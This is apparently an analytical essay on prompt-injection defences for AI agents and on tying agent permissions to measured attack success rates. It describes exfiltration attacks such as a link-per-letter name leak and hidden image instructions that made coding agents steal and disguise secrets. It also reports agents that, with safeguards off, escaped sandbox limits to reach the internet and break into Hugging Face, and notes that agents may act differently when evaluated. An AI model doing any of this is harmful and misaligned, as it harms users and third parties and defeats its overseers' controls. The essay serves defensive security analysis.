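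In CaMeL, planted text can't add a step to the plan, and a value can't be used in an action if the policies forbid it. This holds however easily an attacker can fool either of CaMeL's models, provided that the policies are right and the interpreter works. The protection doesn't cover text that only misinforms the user, which the designers deliberately excluded.

CaMeL's guarantee rests on its design and has no formal proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two leaks in its tracking. In one, CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program runs the line that changes it. A program can therefore reveal a secret, such as whether a bank balance is above some figure, by skipping that line.

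### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking jobs with attacks planted in them. An undefended agent completed 84%. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, but it used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks than earlier ones had. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed the task in only 18 of the 48 runs, about half as many as with the checks off, because the policies were so strict that they made many of the tasks impossible.

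Most of the protection came from writing the plan first. In about two-thirds of the pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never call. Even in the remaining third, CaMeL running on one model with its checks off resisted 138 of 141 attacks. Turning the checks on stopped the other three but halved the work the agent completed. An owner might reasonably reject that loss for an agent that manages a calendar and accept it for one that manages a bank account.

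CaMeL can also be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents on 17 tasks that involved operating a computer desktop. CaMeL's models wrote about 35 times as much text as the undefended agent, at a total cost of $5.40. FIDES, another system based on information-flow control, cost $76.07.

### Jobs that need all three properties

The most common complaint about these designs is that they rule out the jobs people most want done. Meta admits that some sought-after uses don't fit the Rule of Two, such as a process that runs in the background with nobody available to approve anything. Wang and colleagues found that most defences can't support tasks that require an agent to act on what it reads. These tasks are a problem for CaMeL too, because its planning model can't base a plan on an email that it isn't allowed to read.

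*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the wording of a user's request affects an attack's chance of success. It sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. A fully specified request, such as "Change my address to" a stated address, leaves nothing to outside text. A partly specified one, such as "Pay the bill in this file", leaves the amount and the recipient to the file. An open one, such as "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" with a link to the list, leaves everything to the list. Against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a single fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases with fully specified requests, 63.9% with partly specified ones and 87.5% with open ones.

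Three defences that restrict actions from outside the model (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept the hijacking rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. But on many of the open requests, Progent and DRIFT did so by limiting the agent to read-only tools, which also stopped it from making the changes needed to complete the user's to-do list.

One reply is to make exceptions narrow and visible. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plan can "endorse" a piece of untrusted data, which means openly declaring that the agent will trust it for a particular purpose. The plan contains these endorsements before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. On the banking tasks, the agent completed about twice as many as CaMeL did with its checks on, and it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. So CaMeL may fail many tasks because of its particular policies and not because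 of the approach.

Both failures involved the same task. The user told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No system of labels can help much there, because the user has let the file's contents determine the payment. The only options are to forbid the task or to have somebody judge whether the payment looks right.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest that text can inform a decision without having the authority to approve it. This distinction would let agents keep some of these jobs. A company directory, for example, may tell an agent which address belongs to an approved recipient, but it can't add a recipient to the approved list. An agent could then learn a lot from outside text while its permissions stayed where the user set them, though it would still need accurate records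 of where each piece of text came from.

### People who approve without reading

When an agent needs all three properties, the usual safeguard is to have a person approve its actions. The evidence that this works is poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

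Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than usual about the damage, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode. But the gap is wide, since the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier let through.

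Supporters of the second policy can answer that agents should ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste more than caution, but they suggest that people read the plans. CaMeL would suit this arrangement because its complete plan exists before the agent reads anything untrusted.

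The other answer is to let a model approve the agent's actions, as auto mode does. Willison has shifted on this, and in August 2026 he accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He still wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, which included a commissioned test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. He also thought auto mode might miss a software package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package before running the tests. His conclusion was to put more effort into running agents that can't reach anything harmful.

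Anthropic's result is a problem for the strict form of the policy, because the Rule of Two sends the riskiest agents to a human reviewer, and in this experiment the human was a much weaker check than the classifier. But if a classifier approves actions instead, an agent's permissions depend on how well a model resists manipulation, which the policy was meant to avoid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises this objection to using one model to guard another, since an attacker can write text that fools the guard too.

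### Attackers who adapt

Defences inside models have tended to look strong against a fixed list of attacks and then fail against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Narisetty and colleagues warned that "out-of-band" defences, which enforce rules outside the model, had also been tested almost entirely on fixed lists. In June 2026 they tried an adaptive attack on one such defence.

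Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, a system in which ordinary code checks every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them as results come in, so they targeted that model. Their planted text presented the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings (banking, the chat program Slack, and an office workspace). They ran the whole test three times.

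| Average over the three settings | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, one planted text per case | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The defence held, and the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that in making the text sound harmless to the model that writes the rules, they also made it less forceful to the agent. This was one mild attack on one weak model, and every attack in the workspace setting failed even with no defence, so the result is encouraging and not much more. They also didn't try an attack that uses only actions the rules already permit. (LaunchSafe, where they work, builds its own security tools on this kind of defence.)

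Ma and colleagues used a stronger attack, in which a language model rewrote each planted text over six rounds, learning only how often each version succeeded. Against DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 2.6% with the fixed attack to 6.4%, and it also more than doubled on two other models. DRIFT relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and Ma and colleagues think this made it easier to beat. The rate against PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognise planted instructions, rose from zero to 28.0%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

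*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar split on the simpler problem of keeping secrets out of a model's replies. An automated attacker that learned from its failures eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter written in ordinary code checked each reply before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

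Ordinary code fails differently, because its programmers overlooked something. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't make it visit an address with stolen data written into it. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links, which closed that route regardless of how an attacker words the request, whereas a model trained to refuse Paul's wording might still be manipulated by different wording.

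The more serious worry is that capable agents will find these gaps themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident at OpenAI involving agents that were being evaluated with some safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct access to the internet but could fetch software packages through a shared service. They used that service to pass messages between runs that should have been separate and to reach the internet, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No outsider had told them to do this. The paper replies that OpenAI's barriers were incomplete, since the package service could make requests that nobody checked, and that engineers can inspect and tighten written rules in a way they can't with a model's dispositions. That is a fair reply, but it requires engineers to find every gap before the agents do. An owner who isn't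 sure they have done so has a reason to care how often the agent looks for gaps.

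## The case for weighing measured susceptibility against possible harm

Under the third policy, the owner weighs how often outsiders manage to manipulate an agent in tests against the damage the agent could do. The owner may therefore keep an agent with a good score away from sensitive work, or give one with a bad score tasks where it could do little damage.

Security researchers call this risk-adaptive access control, and they first proposed it for people. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, studied why organisations struggled to share sensitive information and blamed overly rigid rules. It suggested handing out tokens, each worth a set amount of risk, such as the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for one day. JASON had no method for calculating what a token was worth, but Cheng, Rohatgi and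 colleagues supplied one in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007).

### Putting a number on a leak

Under ordinary multi-level security, a person may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as the document's sensitivity. Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, treat this as a crude estimate of risk, in which a leak is impossible on one side of the line and certain on the other. They point out that most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances, so "impossible" can't be right. Their replacement is:

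risk = chance of a leak × value of the information

The value is the damage a leak would do. The chance of a leak has two parts. One is the chance that the reader lets something slip by accident, which counts for less when the reader badly needs the material. The other is the chance that the reader gives in to temptation. To estimate that, Cheng and colleagues compute a "temptation index", which in their worked example is:

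temptation = 10^(document's level − person's level) ÷ (11 − document's level)

An S-shaped curve then turns the index into a probability:

chance of giving in = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − temptation))

Take a person cleared to level 5, and suppose that the value of a document rises tenfold with each level. Leaving accidents aside, the formulas give:

| Document's level | Temptation | Chance of a leak | Value | Risk |
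|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.014 | 4.8% | 10,000 | about 480 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.6% | 100,000 | about 5,600 |
| 6 | 2 | 26.9% | 1,000,000 | about 269,000 |
| 7 | 25 | nearly 100% | 10,000,000 | about 10,000,000 |

The organisation then sets two risk thresholds. The system allows requests below the "soft boundary" and refuses those above the "hard boundary". It allows requests between the two with some mitigation, such as closer auditing, an isolated computer, or a charge against a risk budget that the person can't overspend. The organisation can move both boundaries. Cheng and colleagues imagine a brokerage that loosens them during a market crisis, when a lack of information would do more harm than a leak. They also imagine a hedge fund manager who occasionally needs detailed secrets about one company. Under the old rules, the firm must either show the manager nearly everything or provide only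 sanitised summaries. With a risk budget, the manager can use part of it to see one company's file, and the firm keeps a record of the access.

Nobody measured the probabilities. The lowest one the curve gives, for the most trusted person reading the least sensitive document, is about 4.7%, and that figure comes from the curve's shape rather than any study of leakers. Cheng and colleagues admit that they are guessing, but reply that every access policy is a guess and theirs is at least an open one. That's fair, but multiplying a guess by a value still gives a guess. With AI agents the probabilities can be measured, because a tester can attack an agent and count how often the attacks succeed.

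In another respect, AI agents are a worse fit for the method. IBM's prototype let only people take calculated risks. Programs stayed under strict rules and could never read above their level, partly because a rogue or faulty program might mislabel what it had read and so expose it to the wrong person. Extending the method to AI agents, which are programs that strangers can talk to, relaxes a rule that its inventors kept for software.

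### Applying the rule to an agent

For an agent, the calculation needs three quantities:

- p, the chance that one attacker's campaign succeeds;
- L, the loss if it does;
- T, the loss that the owner will tolerate per campaign, on average.

The owner grants access only while p × L ≤ T. Suppose that T is $1,000, a figure assumed here for illustration. An agent with a p of 2% may then have access that could cost up to $50,000, because 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. An agent with a p of 20% may have access that could cost up to $5,000. (Published tests have produced rates of both sizes.)

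Since p covers a whole campaign, it includes every retry. The earlier agent with a 1% score had a p of about 63% against an attacker who sent it 100 messages, so its limit would be roughly $1,600 rather than the $100,000 calculated from the 1% score.

Here is the rule applied to four permissions at a small company, with the losses also assumed.

| Permission | L | p × L at 2% | p × L at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
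| Edit the team calendar | $500 | $10 | $100 |
| Issue refunds, up to a total limit | $4,000 | $80 | $800 |
| Pay invoices, up to a total limit | $40,000 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Change payroll details | $300,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |

The 2% agent may do the first three jobs and the 20% agent only the first two. If the company copies Cheng and colleagues and sets a hard boundary at, say, $10,000, then payroll for the 2% agent and invoices for the 20% agent fall in the middle band. The company might allow them if it holds each payment for a day. A delay may work better than asking someone to approve each payment, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

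An owner can satisfy the rule by lowering either number. Cutting p by a factor of ten takes better training or new safeguards, then another round of testing, while a single spending limit written in ordinary code may cut L by as much. I suspect most owners who did this calculation honestly would spend more time on L.

L depends on the whole set of permissions, though, and can't always be found by adding up the rows. Access to customer records and the ability to send email, two parts of the lethal trifecta, are much more dangerous together than apart. Limits also have to apply to totals, because a cap of $50 per refund doesn't help much against an attacker who can make the agent issue a thousand refunds.

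### What p × L leaves out

The rule applies to each campaign separately, so it doesn't account for the number of campaigns. An agent at the $1,000 limit that faces one attacker a year costs its owner an average of $1,000 a year. If 500 people a year attack it through a public web form, the average could approach $500,000. The number of attackers probably also depends on L, since thieves prefer agents that can pay them. Cheng and colleagues address a related problem by capping the organisation's total risk and dividing it among the staff, and a company with 200 agents would need something similar.

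Weighing susceptibility against possible harm also leaves out the benefit of granting the permission. If an agent saves a company $30,000 a month by paying invoices, refusing the permission over an expected loss of a few thousand dollars could be silly. One could compare the benefit with the expected loss over the same month. But the company gets the saving, while much of the loss from a leak of customer records may fall on customers who never agreed to the trade.

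An average also treats very different dangers as equal. A 2% chance of losing $50,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion both come to $1,000. A company can recover from the smaller loss but not the larger, and a refund can't undo the leak of a medical file. Cheng and colleagues make their temptation index approach infinity as a document nears the highest level of sensitivity, because they think machines shouldn't make such decisions at all. They also suggest considering how much the loss might vary, as well as its average. An owner of agents could put the first idea into practice by setting a maximum L that no test score can raise. This would also avoid relying on very small values of p, which would take an enormous amount of testing to confirm.

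Finally, copies of an agent can fail together. Suppose that 1,000 companies run the same agent, each with a p of 2% and an L of $50,000, and that someone attacks all of them. If the outcomes were independent, about 20 companies would lose $50,000 each, and rarely more than 35. If instead a single planted text either works on every copy or fails on every copy, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 companies lose $50,000, or $50 million in total. The average total loss is $1 million either way. Each company sees only a risk it has agreed to accept, and only the vendor, an insurer or a regulator can see the possible $50 million loss. ForcedLeak was a flaw of this kind, since it affected every company with the same setup.

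### RATION and running totals

Risk-based access control was never widely adopted for people. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, suggest in *RATION* that ordinary permissions worked well enough for staff who mostly act in good faith, fear punishment and can do only a limited amount in a day. Agents act at machine speed and aren't deterred by consequences, so the paper revives risk-based control for them.

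The RATION system starts with a language model that extracts any explicit limits from the user's request, such as the one address the agent may email or the most it may spend. The model also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. For each category, RATION has records of how many tool calls, changes or outside contacts, and tokens past runs needed. It sets a threshold for each count that 95% of those runs stayed under. Ordinary code then keeps a running total of each count. The code blocks any tool call that would break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the category's list. If a call would push a count past its threshold, the code holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half.

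A running count can catch harm that a check on each action would miss. Du and colleagues give the example of planted text that makes an agent restart a service over and over. The agent has permission for every restart, but the service never stays up.

RATION was tested on four benchmarks. On DTap, the hardest, attackers succeeded in 38.7% of attacked runs with no defence and 16.5% with RATION. The agent also completed slightly more of its users' tasks under attack with RATION than with no defence. On the other three benchmarks, RATION cut attackers' success rate to 1.4% of attacked runs or less. It did especially well on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack there but completed none of the tasks, even when nobody was attacking, while RATION completed 63.3% and the undefended agent 68.3%.

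The running counts of behaviour contributed only a small part of this reduction. On AgentDyn, the explicit limits alone cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds on behaviour lowered it to 1.4%. Most of the protection therefore came from holding the agent to what its user had asked for, which people who assume any agent can be manipulated would also recommend.

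RATION measures how unusual an agent's activity is during a task. It doesn't calculate p or estimate L, and it would treat a robust agent and an easily manipulated one the same if they made the same calls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) comes closer to the third policy in one respect, because it makes permissions depend on evidence. An agent's owner sets its maximum permissions, and the agent gets only those that current evidence supports. In Shajari's example, a trading agent passed its evaluation under normal market conditions. When the market becomes volatile, that evaluation no longer applies, and the agent is limited to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations. Its permissions can expand again later. The result of a manipulation test could serve as evidence in such a system, although the example concerns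 volatility, not attackers. Shajari has tested the design only with a simulated broker.

### Schemes that grade agents

Several organisations and researchers have proposed grades for agents, which sounds like the third policy in practice. They mostly grade something other than susceptibility.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The user operates the agent at level 1, collaborates with it at level 2, is consulted by it at level 3 and approves its actions at level 4. At level 5 the user can only watch the agent or use an emergency off-switch. They propose that an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, issue "autonomy certificates" that state the highest level at which an agent may run. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting, and would lapse if any of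 them changed.

To find an agent's level, testers would give it a set of tasks and let it work alone. If it fell short of a pass mark, they would repeat the exercise with more and more help from a user until it passed. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not how easily it can be manipulated. An agent could finish every task alone, and so reach level 5, while obeying every instruction that a stranger had planted in its files. A certificate also doesn't determine what the agent can access. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator, which would be highly autonomous and nearly harmless. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels to help companies sort their agents into risk tiers.

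The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) changes an agent's permissions by moving it between four levels named after jobs. An Intern may only read and report, a Junior recommends actions for a person to approve, a Senior acts and tells people afterwards, and a Principal works alone within its field. To be promoted, an agent must pass five "gates": performance, security, business value, a clean incident record and sign-off by the people responsible. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

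Only promotion to Principal requires adversarial testing, and the framework gives no pass mark for it. A Senior agent may already process refunds and use credentials without such a test, though it must have passed a penetration test, which is an attempt to break into the system around it. Some of the other gates are weak evidence about manipulation. Eight weeks without a critical incident means little if nobody attacked the agent in those weeks. A Junior becomes eligible for promotion when people accept more than 95% of its recommendations, so an agent might earn its promotion from inattentive reviewers. (The Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) makes the framework part of a wider scheme for governing agents.)

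Neither grading scheme ties permissions to an agent's measured chance of being manipulated. The Alliance's adversarial test could do this if someone added a pass mark and applied it at lower levels.

### What industry and governments advise

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body founded by leading AI developers, comes close to stating half of the rule. It says the potential damage from an agent's failure scales directly with the trust and permissions its user has granted, which describes L. It gives no score for p and no threshold. It lists two of the missing pieces as open research problems: standard benchmarks for attacks on agents, and permissions that last only for one task. Until research on prompt injection matures, the Forum recommends limiting tools and actions in ways that no text can override.

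Governments are more cautious. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice covers every agent, however well it does in tests. The guidance also warns that agents may change their behaviour while being evaluated, which is one reason to distrust tests.

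ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an imaginary procurement agent to show how L grows unnoticed. For convenience, an organisation gives the agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and it reviews the agent's permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments under a trusted name, so the logs look normal. The organisation would have learned little about this loss by testing the agent's susceptibility on its first day, because much of L built up later.

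A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises the approach as progressive deployment that starts with lower-risk tasks. This allows organisations to give agents more access later, but they would need a figure for T to decide what test an agent must pass first, and that headline advice doesn't include one.

### Can an owner trust a p below 1?

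Assuming that any agent can be manipulated effectively sets p to 1. If T is $1,000, no agent could then have access worth more than $1,000 to an attacker. The third policy allows more access only because it relies on a measurement, and supporters of the stricter policy have good reasons not to trust that measurement.

Cryptographers wouldn't accept a p of 2%. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, want to bring their field's standards to agents. In cryptography, a system counts as secure only if every attacker with feasible computing power has a negligible advantage. An attacker who succeeds in one of every 50 campaigns has far more than that. But cryptographers can offer proofs based on well-studied mathematical problems, and nobody has such a proof for a language model that reads strangers' email. Banks instead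 accept a measurable rate of card fraud and limit the loss on each card. Limiting losses works up to a point for money, but much less well for secrets.

A more practical objection is that p depends on the attacker. Du and colleagues found an attack success rate of 6.4% for RATION on DTap's telecom tasks with the benchmark's fixed attacks. The rate rose to 15.7% when an adaptive attacker could make up to 200 attempts per task. An owner who had taken 6.4% as p would have allowed an L of about $15,600 and, against the adaptive attacker, accepted an average loss of about $2,450 per campaign, nearly two and a half times the limit. All the successful adaptive attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which are outside the model and which RATION's designers had assumed nobody could tamper with. Once they protected the descriptions, the rate fell by a factor of 13, to 1.2%, even though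 the attacker had adapted to the new protection.

I don't think this defeats the policy, but it changes how an owner should use it. The owner should estimate p by having the strongest attacker they can find target the whole system with its safeguards on, then add a margin. Enforcing L in ordinary code also limits the damage from errors in p. An owner who allowed $15,600 can lose no more than that in a campaign, even if the estimate of p was wrong, while an owner who cleared the agent for everything has no such limit.

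Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, object to deciding on trust in advance. They reviewed 89 sources and argue that a system should decide on each action when the agent attempts it, by checking whose authority the agent is using and whether the text that prompted the action was authorized to prompt it. This is compatible with the third policy, because an owner can use p × L to decide which tools an agent gets and still have code check every call. They also name limits on accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems, and those limits keep L from growing one permitted step at a time.

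According to the abstract of *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences*, malicious users may do damage before any mitigation takes effect. Closer auditing deters a clerk who expects to be caught, but it only records what a hijacked agent did. For agents, the middle band should therefore rely on measures that take effect before harm occurs, such as spending caps and delayed payments.

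Supporters of vetting make the opposite objection, that this approach is too lenient. US adjudicators resolve any doubt against the candidate, and would find it strange to give access to someone they expected to betray their trust in 2% of attempts to manipulate them. For the most sensitive material they are probably right, and setting a maximum L has the same effect. For a refund desk, the same standard would exclude every agent now available and perhaps many people.

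They could add that p covers only manipulation by outsiders. The misaligned models that Pistillo and colleagues worry about might misuse their access without any attacker, and an agent that scores well on p could be one of them. An owner could add a second term, the chance of such misuse multiplied by the loss it would cause. But testers can't plant an agent's own bad aims in a web page and count how often it acts on them, so any figure for that chance would be closer to Cheng and colleagues' temptation index than to a measurement.

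## Can susceptibility to prompt injection be measured?

An owner who wants to weigh susceptibility against harm needs a value for p, the chance that one attacker's campaign succeeds, and developers now publish similar figures. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of hijacking its model Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance of hijacking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures come from one set of attacks on a few kinds of work, and changing the attacks or the work can change a score substantially, so they may not hold for a company deciding which agent can pay its invoices.

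### How a test works

The tester builds a scenario, such as a mock office with a mailbox, some files and a request to summarise the morning's email. The tester also picks a hidden goal, such as getting the agent to forward the company's internal messages to an outside address. An attacker, either a person or another AI model, writes text meant to achieve that goal, and the tester puts it where the agent will read it. After the agent has done its job, a program checks what happened, for example whether a message went to the outside address, and records a success or a failure. Depending on the test, the attacker gets one, ten or 200 attempts at each scenario.

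An attack's success rate can honestly be reported as the share of attempts that succeed or as the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and both measures are common. In one of the coding tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (a system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model), the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third.

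Testers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a public competition in which an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from its user. If an agent sent a payroll file to a stranger but mentioned this in its summary to the user, the attack would have counted as a failure.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent doesn't do much. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on AgentPI, a benchmark they built from five kinds of context-dependent task, and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast all at the same time. A score for resisting attacks therefore means little without a score for completing ordinary work.

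### What more attempts do

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. A single attempt against Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100.

If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

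1 − (1 − 0.047)^k

This comes to 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The reported figure is a little lower at 10 attempts and much lower at 100, probably because some scenarios are far harder to attack than others. A hypothetical mix in which no attack ever works in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the rest, fits the reported results almost exactly.

| Attempts | Reported | Every attempt alike | 37% of scenarios unbreakable |
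|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Other mixtures would fit too, and probably no real scenario is completely unbreakable. But if the truth is anything like this, 63% is the share of jobs in which an attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed, rather than the risk any one agent faces. Agents in the other jobs are safe. An owner needs to know which kind of job their own agent has, and the average doesn't show that.

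Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 using a computer desktop are even more lopsided. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all, and about 15 of them succeeded (0.54%). All of the successes were in one scenario, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5% per attempt. The 2,600 attempts at the other 13 scenarios all failed. If the successes had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

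The usual calculation, in which a 1% score becomes a 63% risk after 100 messages, therefore tends to overstate the risk for an average job, though it can understate the risk for a particular one. It also doesn't account for attackers who study each failure, who should do better on the 50th attempt than on the first.

(Opus 4.5 is an old model by now. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave Mythos 5 a rate of 4.8% within 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios.)

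### Code, desktops and browsers

Scores also vary with the surface, the setting where an agent works and an attacker can reach it. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. On a desktop, where the model looks at the screen and operates ordinary programs, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two rates equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests used 14 desktop scenarios.

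The Opus 5 card gives comparable figures for three newer models on three surfaces. All the models were tested without added safeguards and with extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before acting.

| Model | Coding: attempts that succeed (scenarios broken) | Desktop | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
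| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half of the browser scenarios, though its coding and desktop results alone gave no reason to expect trouble. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the desktop, at least when measured by attempts, but far better in the browser.

Browsers may not explain all of this, because the columns also differ in who was attacking. For the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, practised on the same scenarios against older models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. For the desktop test, Shade trained directly on the test cases. The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, who are hired to find weaknesses in systems, and they had 10 attempts at each scenario instead of 200. Anthropic hasn't run the same attacker on all three tests, so nobody can tell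 how much of the gap between 0.45% and 29.7% comes from the surface.

The software around the model can matter just as much. *Shattering the 99% Security Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment called Ghostcommit, in which researchers hid instructions in an image and gave it to several coding agents running on the same Claude Sonnet model. Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, rejected the instructions in all ten tests. Cursor and Antigravity obeyed them all ten times, taking secrets from a settings file, disguising them as numbers in the code and publishing the code. The researchers later saw similar differences between products with Gemini and GPT-5.5.

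No single score for that Sonnet model could have described all three products. An owner deploys a model inside a product with particular tools and safeguards, and p is a property of that whole system.

### Comparing one maker with another

The July 2026 comparison used a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, desktop work and tool use. In each scenario, the attacker aimed for an irreversible outcome, such as data theft, file deletion or a payment. The testers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

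| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Fable 5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the rest come from Anthropic's card. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without additional safeguards, so the difference between 2.6% and 2.8% is probably noise. Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 isn't much bigger than that difference.

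The gap between Anthropic's models and the others is harder to interpret. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the other makers' models ran as the public gets them, possibly with safeguards that would have helped them. The source of the attacks is a more serious complication. Anthropic warns that the score of another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, isn't directly comparable because it was a target in the competition that produced the attacks. A model will look worse on attacks that people spent weeks developing against it.

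That September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra on a newer version of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks from the same Gray Swan project. This rate is not directly comparable to Opus 5's 2.0%, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 20.0% in July, scored 27.0% on the larger set. Either the new attacks are harder or something else about the test changed.

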